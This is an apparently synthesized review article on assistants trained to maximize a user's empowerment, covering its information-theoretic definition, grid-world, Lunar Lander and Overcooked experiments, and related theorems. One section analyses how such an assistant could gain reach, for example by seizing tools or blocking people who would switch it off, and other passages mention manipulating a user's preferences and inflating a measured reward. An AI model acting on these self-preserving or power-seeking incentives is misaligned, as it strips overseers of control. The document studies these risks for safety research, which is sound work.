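# Assistants that maximize a person's options, and what they do to their own reach and to other people

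## What does it mean for an assistant to maximize a person's options?

An option-maximizing assistant is an artificial agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, that researchers train to widen the range of things a person (the user) can bring about. Its training rewards it when the user can reach more places or has more control over what happens next, whatever the user then does with that control. Unlike most designs for helpful machines, it does not estimate what the user wants and work towards that goal. The usual measure of control is empowerment, a quantity from information theory that dates from 2005. Researchers first applied it to single agents and only later to agents that help someone else.

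Maximizing a person's options is appealing because an assistant that never guesses the person's goal can't guess it wrong. But in changing what that person can do, the assistant may also change what it can do itself and what other people nearby can do.

### States, actions and rewards

Nearly all of this work uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training an agent to make a series of decisions. The book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard setup, in which an agent interacts with an environment that is always in some state. In a small grid world, the state might be the position of every person, robot and box. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state, and training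 adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The states, actions, transition rule and reward function together make up a Markov decision process.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. For an assistant, γ determines how far ahead it is worth helping. When γ is near 0, only the obstacle next to the user is worth clearing, but as γ approaches 1, it becomes worthwhile to clear obstacles that the user will meet much later.

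The reward function alone therefore has to define what counts as help. The natural candidate is whatever the user wants, but nobody can write that down as a formula in advance.

### Helping by inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of what a person does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Giving a robot that function as its own would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people's behaviour in the morning often reveals a desire for coffee, and a robot with the same reward function would try to get coffee for itself.

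They instead proposed a two-player game in which the user and the assistant receive the same reward at every step. The user knows the reward function, while the assistant starts with only a probability for each possible function. Later authors call this an assistance game. The shared reward gives the assistant a reason to learn the function and the user a reason to teach it, so the rules don't have to tell them to.

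In one of their examples, a user teaches the assistant by making two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The assistant then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ, but the assistant doesn't know θ. A user with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and, acting alone, would make two of them, worth 1.02. Suppose the assistant sees that choice, assumes the user was only maximizing the value of those two items, and considered every θ equally likely beforehand. It concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the user. If the user instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less, the assistant can infer that the user values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

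For years researchers could solve such games only when the list of possible goals was short. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of possible goals from fewer than 20 to more than 10^400. Its assistant helps a player build a house in the game Minecraft without seeing the plan. In simulation, a model of a human player working alone completed 70.8 percent of the house with about 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed 79.8 percent, and the simulated player needed 158 actions. Real participants also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. A vast number of possible goals therefore does not rule out goal inference, at least where the goals share a structure, as houses do. The method still needs a good model of how people act, and Laidlaw and colleagues put much of their effort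 into finding one.

### Why some researchers avoid the inference

One reason for doing without goals is that behaviour doesn't fully determine them. A person walking down a corridor might be heading for any of the rooms along it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that, under the models of behaviour most common in the field, several reward functions typically fit the same policy equally well. Every inference also relies on a model of how people turn wants into actions, and they argue that no such model will ever be free of error. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded that a very mild mistake in the model of behaviour can produce a very large mistake in the inferred reward.

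A person's goals also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. It isn't clear which request the assistant should honour. Worse, an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about health than to help her eat well, and Alice would end up truly satisfied. The paper compares eight ways to define what the assistant should aim for when preferences change. Each one either gave the assistant an incentive to influence the user in undesirable ways or made it so cautious that in many settings the best policy was to do nothing.

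*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates people who are finding out what they wanted all along from people whose values really change, through drift, deliberate choice or transformation. The first kind of change is easier to handle because there is still a fixed target to estimate, while with the second there may be none. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that an assistant fitted to a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

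Theorists have begun to study assistance games in which the user's preference changes from round to round. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient learning rules for both players. With these rules, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of computational problems that most theorists think are different are actually the same. The guarantee holds only if preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, so it doesn't cover Alice's case, in which the assistant's conduct shapes what she wants.

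A wrong guess about a person's goal can also do harm. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built a grid world in which a simulated user walks towards a goal among blocks that only the assistant can move. The assistant infers the goal from the user's steps. When it was mistaken or unsure, it sometimes put a block on the true goal. The user then stopped in the cell beside the goal and waited. Waiting gave the assistant no new evidence, so the block stayed there until time ran out.

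Du and colleagues also argue that the way an assistant helps matters even if it infers the person's goal perfectly. For example, a robot could help someone get down a hallway full of heavy objects by carrying the person to the far end or by clearing a path so the person can walk. Both serve the goal, but only clearing the path leaves the person as the one who acts. A reward for increasing the person's control favours that option without a separate rule about autonomy.

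An assistant that maximizes options still has to make assumptions, because it needs to know which actions are open to the user and where they lead. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) describe an assistant that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals but needs a model of how people would behave if they had each of many possible goals. Skalse and Abate's worry about faulty models of behaviour applies there too, though the error would distort the assistant's estimate of what people can do rather than what they want.

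### Empowerment

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that any agent could usefully increase, whatever its body or task. Their examples were mobility in board games, status among chimpanzees and money among people, all of which let the holder do many different things if the need arises. This ability depends on how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about, not on how many actions are available to it. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has no control over what happens, so it has less choice than an agent that can reliably put the world into either of two states.

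Their solution treats acting as sending a message. The agent "transmits" an action A, and the environment delivers a later state S′. The mutual information between the two, written I(A; S′), is the average number of bits that the later state reveals about the action:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here H(S′) is the entropy of the later state, a measure in bits of how uncertain it is beforehand. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is large when many outcomes are possible and the action settles which one occurs. It also depends on how often the agent takes each action, so Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv took the largest value over all possible probability distributions p(a) on actions:

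empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

For a horizon of n steps, A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the state at the end of it. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of a channel. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv stress in *Empowerment*, a second paper from the same year, that capacity depends only on the channel. Empowerment therefore describes what the agent could do in its situation, regardless of what it usually does.

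Suppose a user at a junction must leave by one of four open exits and always gets through the one they choose. If the user picks each exit a quarter of the time, the outcome has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty. No other distribution over the exits gives a higher value, so the user's empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two exits, two outcomes remain and empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. An assistant that clears both boxes adds 1 bit. The first box it moves adds 0.58 bits and the second only 0.42, because on a logarithmic scale each further exit adds less than the one before. Going from 32 exits to 64 would also add 1 bit.

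Empowerment depends on how reliably a person can reach each outcome, as well as on how many outcomes they can reach. Suppose two exits are open but the floor is slippery, so the user ends up at the intended exit nine times in ten and at the other one time in ten. Both exits are still reachable, but empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0.53. Simpler measures of "choice", which count the states an agent can reach, agree with empowerment only when the outcome of each action is certain.

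Du and colleagues illustrate the benefit of maximizing empowerment with a robot that controls four doors for a user who wants to go through door C. If the robot tries to infer the user's goal, it mistakenly settles on B and opens only that door. If it maximizes empowerment instead, it opens both B and C, and the user walks through C. Opening A and D as well would add nothing, because A is too small for the user to fit through and D leads to the same place as C. If we count only the places beyond the doors, the user has two possible outcomes, or 1 bit of empowerment, whether the robot opens B and C or all four. The robot would also reach 1 bit by opening B and D and leaving C shut. The measure treats two routes to the same place as equivalent, which is a problem only if the user cares which route they take.

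Which outcomes count as different depends on how the designer describes the state. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an open grid, where five steps can take it to any of 61 cells, for an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A nearby box that the agent cannot move lowers this slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst. A box that the agent can push raises it, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now finish in the same cell with the box in different places. An assistant rewarded for raising the user's score would have a reason to leave pushable boxes around the user, even if the user had no use for them.

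The original definition measures outcomes at the agent's own sensor, so the pushable box adds no extra bits if the agent cannot perceive it. This measure is also easy to inflate. The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* observes that in a world made of text, a command that just echoes what the agent types would bring the measure close to its maximum. Work on assistance generally measures the state of the environment instead.

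Turning empowerment into an objective for an assistant takes one more step. Du and colleagues reward the assistant with

R = R_original + c · E_user

where E_user is an estimate of the user's empowerment, c sets its weight, and R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions. No goal of the user appears anywhere in the formula. Heitzig and Potham regard that as a gap, since bits of influence have no clear meaning in terms of what a person can achieve. They substitute a goal-based measure of power, which reflects how many possible goals a person could attain and how reliably.

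### Effective empowerment

Finding the maximum over all distributions of actions takes a lot of computation and requires knowing what would happen under behaviour that nobody has observed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) therefore drops the maximum. Its objective, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between the user's actions and later states under the policies that the user and the assistant actually follow. At each step, the method samples a state a random number of steps ahead, with nearer states more likely, and measures how much information the user's current action gives about it. It then adds up these amounts, discounting later steps. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure, the information that a sequence of H actions gives about the state H steps later.

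At the junction, a user who always turns left has an empowerment of 2 bits, because all four exits are open. Their effective empowerment is zero, because the outcome is certain before they move and H(S′) is therefore zero. Someone with three exits walled up would get the same score. A user who goes left nine times in ten and right otherwise scores 0.47 bits, and only a user who takes all four exits equally often scores 2. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same logic to writing, treating easily predicted text as low in empowerment, so an assistant may as well write it for the person.

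The choice of measure changes what the assistant has reason to do. If boxes block two exits that the user never takes, clearing them adds 1 bit of empowerment but no effective empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents this as an advantage of effective empowerment, because the assistant then opens the way to states the user tends to seek and ignores the rest. The drawback is that confinement can shape habits. If the user stopped trying an exit because a box had blocked it for years, removing the box adds no effective empowerment until the user tries that exit again.

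A low score also depends on what one averages over. Suppose someone needs a different exit each morning and walks straight to it. An observer who knows the day's errand can fully predict which exit the person will use. Without that knowledge, the observer sees the person's choices spread over all four exits, which gives a score of 2 bits.

The literature is inconsistent about which measure it uses. Yang and colleagues write that Du's group used effective empowerment in *AvE*, whereas *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* groups *AvE* with work that looks for the highest achievable value. The formula in *AvE* contains the maximum, which supports the second reading, although the experiments rely on approximations. Yang and colleagues also illustrate effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, where the agent with a key has more effective empowerment even if it chooses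 never to leave. The example illustrates empowerment well, but under their own formula for effective empowerment, a key that the agent never uses adds nothing.

### Whose options?

Each of these scores describes one agent, but most real settings involve at least a user, an assistant and bystanders. The assistant's reward measures the user's options. Bystanders are other people or agents in the same environment whom the assistant is not trained to serve, and the reward usually leaves out their options. At the junction, if the assistant pushes the boxes into a side corridor that a neighbour uses, the user gains 1 bit and the neighbour loses a way out, but the reward includes only the user's gain.

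An assistant's own reach is what it can bring about or prevent, including whether it stays in operation. It can end up with more reach than anyone intended in several ways, which are easy to confuse because the behaviour may look the same from outside. Suppose the boxes at the junction are heavy and there is a winch in a nearby room.

The designers may have rewarded the assistant's reach directly. Du and colleagues mention earlier work on games in which the objective combined the player's empowerment with the supporting agent's. An assistant with this objective has a reason to fetch the winch even when all four exits are clear, because a winch lets it do more things.

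An assistant's reach may also be instrumental, meaning that it helps the assistant earn reward but isn't itself rewarded. An assistant rewarded only for the user's bits will fetch the winch when a box is too heavy to move without it, but would have no reason to if the exits were open and sure to stay open. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* holds that power is useful in this way for almost any final goal. The essay concludes that one could not tell an altruistic system from a selfish one by its words and deeds alone.

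Finally, the assistant may protect what it already has. Suppose it has the winch, and someone comes to take the winch away or switch the assistant off. Blocking the doorway gives the assistant no new ability, but it preserves abilities the assistant could use to help the user later. Heitzig and Potham's objective counts only human power, yet they expect it to give the assistant an incentive to protect itself from harm and disempowerment.

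A designer can remove the direct reward by deleting a term from the objective. Deleting that term doesn't remove the other two, because they reward the assistant's reach only through the user's score, which the designer wants to keep.

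## Do such assistants help people whose goals they never learn?

How much an assistant's side effects matter depends partly on whether it is useful. Most of the early evidence comes from two studies. Du and colleagues trained assistants to clear obstacles for a simulated user and to help people land a simulated spacecraft. Four years later, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues showed how to estimate a user's influence in larger environments. Later work builds on both studies, including *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which extends the approach to language models.

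Users generally did better with these assistants than with the alternatives. But nearly all the users were simulated, and in the test environments, more freedom of movement almost always makes a goal easier to reach.

### Clearing blocks for a trapped user

The grid-world experiment in which goal inference sometimes left a block on the user's goal compared two kinds of assistant. Both can move a block into any adjacent open cell, and both see the user and the blocks but not the goal. The goal-inference assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after every step the user takes. The empowerment assistant assumes only that the user can step into any free neighbouring cell.

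The world was small enough for Du and colleagues to estimate empowerment by counting. They sampled 1,000 trajectories from the current state, counted the distinct final positions of the user and the blocks, and took the logarithm of that count. If the blocks stay put, a user with a block on every side can only end up in the starting cell, so the score is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Opening a gap raises the score, whatever the user's goal is.

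The user started either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. Each set-up had 100 trials with randomly placed goals, and a trial failed if the user hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The assistant that inferred the goal considered either two candidate cells or every cell in the grid, and in some runs the two candidates didn't include the true goal. For comparison, another assistant knew the goal from the start. The "variance proxy" in the last row is a substitute for empowerment that takes less computation.

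| Assistant | User in corner: success (mean steps) | User in centre: success (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
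| Variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

When the user was trapped in the centre, the assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded in every trial, while the one that inferred the user's goal from among all the cells succeeded in half. Users took longer with the empowerment assistant, averaging 4.8 steps, compared with 2.57 when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. One would expect this, because the empowerment assistant has no reason to clear the block in the user's path first.

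The step counts leave out the trials in which the user never arrived, so they make methods that often failed look better than they were. Goal inference over every cell averages 2.27 steps in successful trials, but about 501 if each failure counts as the full 1,000 steps.

The empowerment assistant avoids the deadlock because a block beside the user lowers the user's score wherever the goal is. When a user waits next to a covered goal, moving the block away raises the score. Du and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid that infers the goal when it can and otherwise falls back on empowerment. They concede that goal inference works better when the list of goals is short and correct.

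The 50 percent figure is weaker evidence about goal inference in general. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper complained that it didn't explain exactly how the goal-inference assistant updated its probabilities. The result also depends on how the assistant acted on those probabilities, since one that took proper account of its uncertainty would avoid leaving a block on a cell that might be the goal. *AssistanceZero*, the later Minecraft assistant, handled a vastly longer list of goals.

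Another reviewer observed that in both of Du and colleagues' test environments, being able to reach more states directly improves the chance of success. In the grid, someone boxed in by blocks has to get out before they can do almost anything else. So an assistant can be useful without knowing the goal when nearly every goal has the same first step.

### A cheaper stand-in for empowerment

Counting endings doesn't work for a spacecraft, because its position varies continuously. Nearly every simulated flight would end somewhere slightly different, so the count would nearly equal the number of flights. Better estimates existed in 2020, but they were too slow to compute while a person was playing.

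Du and colleagues instead simulate N short runs from the current state, each consisting of T random actions, and calculate the variance of the final states. This variance replaces the user's empowerment in the assistant's reward, as a bonus with weight c. To test this substitution, they compared the two measures on a simulated pendulum, for which the true empowerment was known. Both were highest when the pendulum stood upright.

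Variance and empowerment can still rank situations very differently. Suppose a user on a straight path can reliably stop at either of two places, one metre to the left or one metre to the right. Empowerment is 1 bit and the variance is 1. If the two places are five metres away on either side, empowerment is still 1 bit, but the variance is 25. Four stopping places a metre apart would give 2 bits and a variance of only 1.25. An assistant rewarded for variance would choose the two distant places over the four close ones.

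Randomness is a bigger problem. If a strong wind blows the user around, the final positions vary widely even though the user controls none of them. The proxy counts that spread as choice. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy works only if noise is equally strong in every state and weak compared with the effect of actions. One reviewer asked what a wheelchair with this reward would do at a busy road. A user who takes the pedestrian crossing almost always ends up on the other side, while jaywalking can end in many ways, so jaywalking has the higher variance.

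The proxy did fairly well in the grid, but users took more steps than with the direct count, and one trial in a hundred failed in the corner. Du and colleagues explain that errors in the proxy occasionally led the assistant to put a block on the goal. An assistant with no beliefs about goals can therefore cause the same failure as one that guesses the goal wrong, if it misjudges the user's options.

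### Twenty people and a lunar lander

The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between a pair of flags. Most people find the game very hard. The assistant shared the controls and received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It passed the player's input through unless it rated that input more than a set margin below the best available action.

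Du and colleagues compared two such assistants. Both earned reward in training for landing at the right site, and one also earned the variance bonus, computed from ten random runs at each state. The site was hidden, but either assistant could learn to infer it from clues in the player's inputs. A reviewer noted that this looks like a mixture of goal inference and empowerment. The experiment therefore tests whether the bonus improves an assistant already rewarded for reaching the goal, not whether it could replace that reward.

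Before recruiting people, the researchers tested the assistants with simulated players. Each was a flawed version of a trained player that landed 58.2 percent of the time on its own. The table gives the percentage of successful landings with the best assistant of each kind.

| Simulated player | Alone | Assistant without bonus | Assistant with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
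| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways, never fires the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped three of the four players and made little difference to the one with slow reactions. But the player who did nothing also landed more often. Since the assistant made those landings by itself, a higher success rate doesn't prove that the player has more control.

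Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then took part. After 25 practice games, each of them played 50 games with each assistant. Half started with each assistant, and nobody knew how the two differed. The assistants had already trained for 500 games with the slow-reacting simulated player, and they kept training as people played. Participants landed 33 percent of the time with the bonus and 17 percent without it (standard deviations 7 and 9), a difference far too large to be due to chance. The study compared the two assistants only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either improved on playing alone. A reviewer also doubted that 50 games were enough for an assistant to learn anything from an individual player.

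On a scale from 1 to 7, participants agreed more strongly that the assistant with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55) and left them in sufficient control (4.7 against 3.6), and less strongly that it often overrode useful inputs (4.5 against 5.35). Only the first difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions. There is clear evidence that the method increased people's success, but not that it increased their control, which is its intended purpose.

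Participants commented that the assistant steadied the craft but took away some of their control over the side thrusters. Most of them could work with that. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues show on their project page that without the bonus, the assistant often let the craft build up too much speed or took over the controls and crashed.

The balance depended on c, which the study set to 0.001. At much higher values, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing. The bonus rewards hovering even if the player wants to land, because a hovering craft can still go in many directions, while one about to touch down has few places left to go.

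The hovering also shows that it is unclear whose options the bonus measures. The player and the assistant both control the craft, and the variance of its final positions in the random runs does not depend on which of them gives the commands. So an assistant that ignored the player completely could keep the whole bonus. Du and colleagues note that the player's control and the assistant's are coupled in this task, but they did not measure them separately.

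### Learning how much the user's actions matter

Simulating random runs requires a model of the environment, and it takes more and more runs to cover all the possibilities as the environment grows. Myers and colleagues instead estimate effective empowerment from recorded experience. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), asks how much easier it becomes to predict a later state once the user's current action is known:

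log [ P(later state | current state, user's action) / P(later state | current state) ]

The average of this quantity is the mutual information between the action and the later state. For the user at the junction who goes left nine times in ten, the quantity is only 0.15 bits for a left turn, because that turn is expected, and 3.32 bits for a right turn. Weighted by how often the user makes each turn, the average is 0.47 bits.

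The assistant doesn't know these probabilities, so it has to learn their ratio. The user and the assistant first act together for a while, and the program then draws many examples from the record. Each example contains a state, the two actions taken in it, and a state reached a random number of steps later.

Three neural networks then turn parts of each example into lists of numbers. The first, φ, receives the state and the actions of both the user and the assistant. The second, φ′, receives the state and only the assistant's action. The third, ψ, receives the later state.

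Contrastive training teaches the networks to tell true pairs from false ones. In a batch of 100 examples, each output of φ belongs with one later state, and the other 99 later states come from different examples. Training adjusts φ and ψ so that the inner product of their outputs (the sum of the products of matching entries) is high for the true pair and low for the false ones. It does the same for φ′ and ψ.

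After enough training, the inner products approach known values:

φ · ψ = log [ P(later state | state, both actions) / P(later state) ] + a constant

φ′ · ψ = log [ P(later state | state, assistant's action) / P(later state) ] + a constant

Subtracting the second from the first cancels P(later state) and leaves the contribution of the user's action, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The assistant's reward is therefore

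r = (φ − φ′) · ψ

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the assistant on this reward. The assistant then gathers more experience with the user, and the cycle repeats.

Because φ′ takes the assistant's action as an input, the assistant gets no reward for outcomes that its own action already makes predictable. The robot in the hallway gets no reward for carrying the user to the far end, since both networks predict that outcome equally well. It gets a positive reward for clearing a path, because the user then decides whether to walk down it. When Myers and colleagues left the assistant's action out of both networks, the assistant learned much less well, especially in grids with many blocks. They think including the action makes the estimate less noisy.

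ESR doesn't need a simulator or a list of goals, but it must observe the user's actions, which may be hard outside a game. The assistant also has to learn by trial and error while working with the user. The method assumes that the assistant and the user observe the same state, and Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that could limit what it observes might raise its measured reward without helping anyone.

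### Harder grids and a shared kitchen

Myers and colleagues first returned to the block-moving grid. With two blocks, ESR and the variance method from *AvE* reached similar rewards, though ESR took longer to learn. On harder grids with 5, 7 and 10 blocks, ESR did significantly better than the variance method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Goal inference and a method that learned a reward function from the user's behaviour also failed on the harder grids.

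An assistant that planned ahead, valuing later gains in the user's influence as well as immediate ones (with a discount factor of 0.9), did far better than one that chose whichever action raised that influence most at that moment. Freeing someone from behind several blocks can take many moves, and the early ones may bring no benefit by themselves.

The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. The simulated user, taken from earlier research, had learned by imitating recorded play. The assistant received the kitchen as an image-like grid. The table shows the pair's average reward in three kitchen layouts. "Reward inference" is the method that learns a reward function from the user's behaviour.

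| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | Variance method from *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR had the highest score in every layout. In Cramped Room it earned 91.33, while the variance method earned 5.13 and the random assistant earned 69.26. The random assistant is the more informative comparison, because the simulated user could evidently get a lot done with a useless partner. ESR beat the random assistant by 32 percent in Cramped Room, 21 percent in Asymmetric Advantages and 40 percent in Coordination Ring. The 40 percent gain is a difference of 2.4 points and comes from only five training runs.

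A bad assistant can leave the user worse off than one that acts at random. In Cramped Room, the pair earned less than a tenth as much with the variance method as with random help, and little more than half as much with reward inference. So an assistant that doesn't infer the user's goals can still get in the user's way. Whether it does depends heavily on how well it estimates the user's influence.

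In Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant learned to wait until the user put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. An assistant trying to serve a dish as soon as possible would presumably have finished filling the second pot. By following the user, the ESR assistant gave the user's choice of pot more effect.

### Does more influence mean more reward?

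These experiments cover a handful of goals. To say something more general, Myers and colleagues proved what they believe is the first formal link between empowerment and reward:

√E ≤ (β / e) · J

E is the user's effective empowerment over time. J is the user's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, over all the reward functions the user might have. β describes how consistently the user chooses better actions, and e is about 2.718. The result holds when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

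The theorem's guarantee depends on two stated assumptions. The first is that the possible reward functions are uniformly distributed, so that no state is more likely than any other to be valuable. The second is that every state is reachable, meaning that some pair of policies for the user and the assistant gives each state a positive probability from any starting point. The theorem also relies on a model of the user, who must choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones, given how the assistant behaves. The ESR algorithm itself doesn't need this model.

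The proof starts from the fact that in a fully reachable world, a single action has almost no direct effect on the very distant future. Where the user spends time in the long run depends on their general behaviour, which depends on their reward function. An action can therefore carry information about the distant future only by revealing something about that function. It reveals much only if the available actions differ in value to the user, which requires that some of them lead to substantial reward.

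The inequality can be rearranged to give a minimum for J, the average reward. With β = 10 and E = 0.04, J is at least 0.054. If E rises to 0.16, the minimum doubles to 0.109. But J can be well above its minimum, so it can fall even as E rises. For example, an assistant could raise E from 0.04 to 0.16 while J falls from 0.5 to 0.2 without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the trained assistants, whose standard discount factor was 0.9.

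*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a single agent that learns a set of skills, then finds out what is rewarding and picks the best skill. In a world with discrete states and evenly spread rewards, the agent's expected reward is at least about half the mutual information between its skills and the states that follow, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The guarantee fails if some states are more likely to matter than others. An agent can then have any amount of influence and gain almost nothing from it.

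It also disappears in continuous spaces where nearby states have similar value. Someone who can stop reliably at any of 1,000 points along one millimetre has almost 10 bits of empowerment, but that doesn't help them cross a room.

Even where the guarantee holds, higher empowerment needn't mean higher reward. Following an example in Ji and colleagues, suppose an assistant can give the user either two perfectly reliable doors or three less reliable ones. Each of the three leads to the intended place eight times in ten and to each of the other two places one time in ten. The two doors give 1 bit of empowerment and the three give 0.66. If the value of each place is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the user tries for the best place, the expected reward is 0.56 with two doors and 0.59 with three. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would choose the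 two doors and leave the user slightly worse off on average.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment can leave a user unable to reach any of their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a user with four possible goals and three time steps. The assistant can connect the user's controls either to the goals or to a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. With the board, the user can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. With the goals, the user can reach one of the four at one of three times or not at all, which makes 13 outcomes, or 3.70 bits. The assistant therefore connects the controls to the switches, and the user can't reach any goal.

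Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that this applies to *AvE* and to ESR whenever a user can control more things than they have goals. For ESR, the result depends on how the user behaves. Someone who only pursues goals never touches the switches, so the board gives them no effective empowerment and the assistant would connect the goals. But if the user flips switches at random, perhaps because they have nothing better to do, the board again scores up to 9 bits.

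Their other example applies more directly to measures like ESR's. If two buttons swap effects, each press still predicts the outcome as well as before, so the mutual information stays the same, but a user who doesn't know about the swap gets the wrong result every time. Myers and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the user's choices already take the assistant's behaviour into account. That assumption is reasonable for someone who has had time to learn the new buttons, but less so for someone using the assistant for the first time.

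### What the studies left out

The theorem concerns J, an average over every reward function the user might have, so an assistant could raise J while making a particular person's goal harder to reach. The risk is obvious for goals that narrow a person's later options, such as having a child, as Myers and colleagues acknowledge.

The grid and Lunar Lander experiments also had no bystanders for the assistant to affect. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier work on this kind of assistance either paired one assistant with one user or assumed that the user and bystanders were adversaries. Myers and colleagues assume a single user, but say their objective could equally be read as empowering every agent other than the assistant. On that reading, a gain to one person can hide a loss to another. Myers and colleagues also warn practitioners to choose carefully whose empowerment they maximize.

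Neither study measured the assistant's own reach. Du and colleagues recorded how often users succeeded, how many steps they took and, in Lunar Lander, what they thought of the assistant. The question about overriding useful inputs comes closest, but players answered it with their impressions of who was in control, which don't measure what the assistant could do. Myers and colleagues recorded the reward users earned and tracked the estimated influence of the user's actions during training.

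The rewards also differ in how they treat the assistant's influence. The variance bonus in Lunar Lander counts everything the craft can do, including what the assistant does with it. In the grid, the count of endings includes the positions of blocks that only the assistant can move, so it would also count some of the assistant's influence if the assistant could act in the sampled trajectories. ESR removes what the assistant's current action already predicts, so it doesn't directly reward the assistant's own influence, but the assistant would still benefit from any ability that let it increase the user's influence later.

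None of the environments gave the assistant a chance to act on such an incentive. Its set of moves was fixed, there were no tools to collect, and nobody could take an ability away or switch the assistant off. An assistant that would seek more reach if it could might therefore have behaved the same in these trials as one that never would.

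## Does rewarding another agent's options also reward the assistant's own?

In Lunar Lander, the bonus for the player's options counted everything the craft could do, whoever was steering. The same problem can arise whenever a designer scores a user's options by the variety of future states, because those states include the assistant. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) described this problem in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* and proposed a correction. They trained assistants to increase another agent's choice, meaning the number or variety of states that agent can reach, and tested them in small grids, a foraging game and a game of tag.

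With the correction, the assistant no longer earns reward for its own freedom of movement, as long as its actions determine where it ends up. It may still have reason to gain reach to help the user.

### Three measures of choice

All three measures begin with a user acting alone. The user follows a partly random policy, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones still happen. Given the current state s, this policy and the environment determine the probability distribution of S′, the user's state n steps later.

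Discrete choice is the number of values of S′ with a probability above zero. It is easy to interpret, but counting states is impractical in a large or continuous world. It also ignores how likely each state is, so a state the user reaches once in a thousand attempts counts as much as one they reach half the time.

Entropic choice takes those probabilities into account by using the entropy of the later state:

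entropic choice = H(S′ | s)

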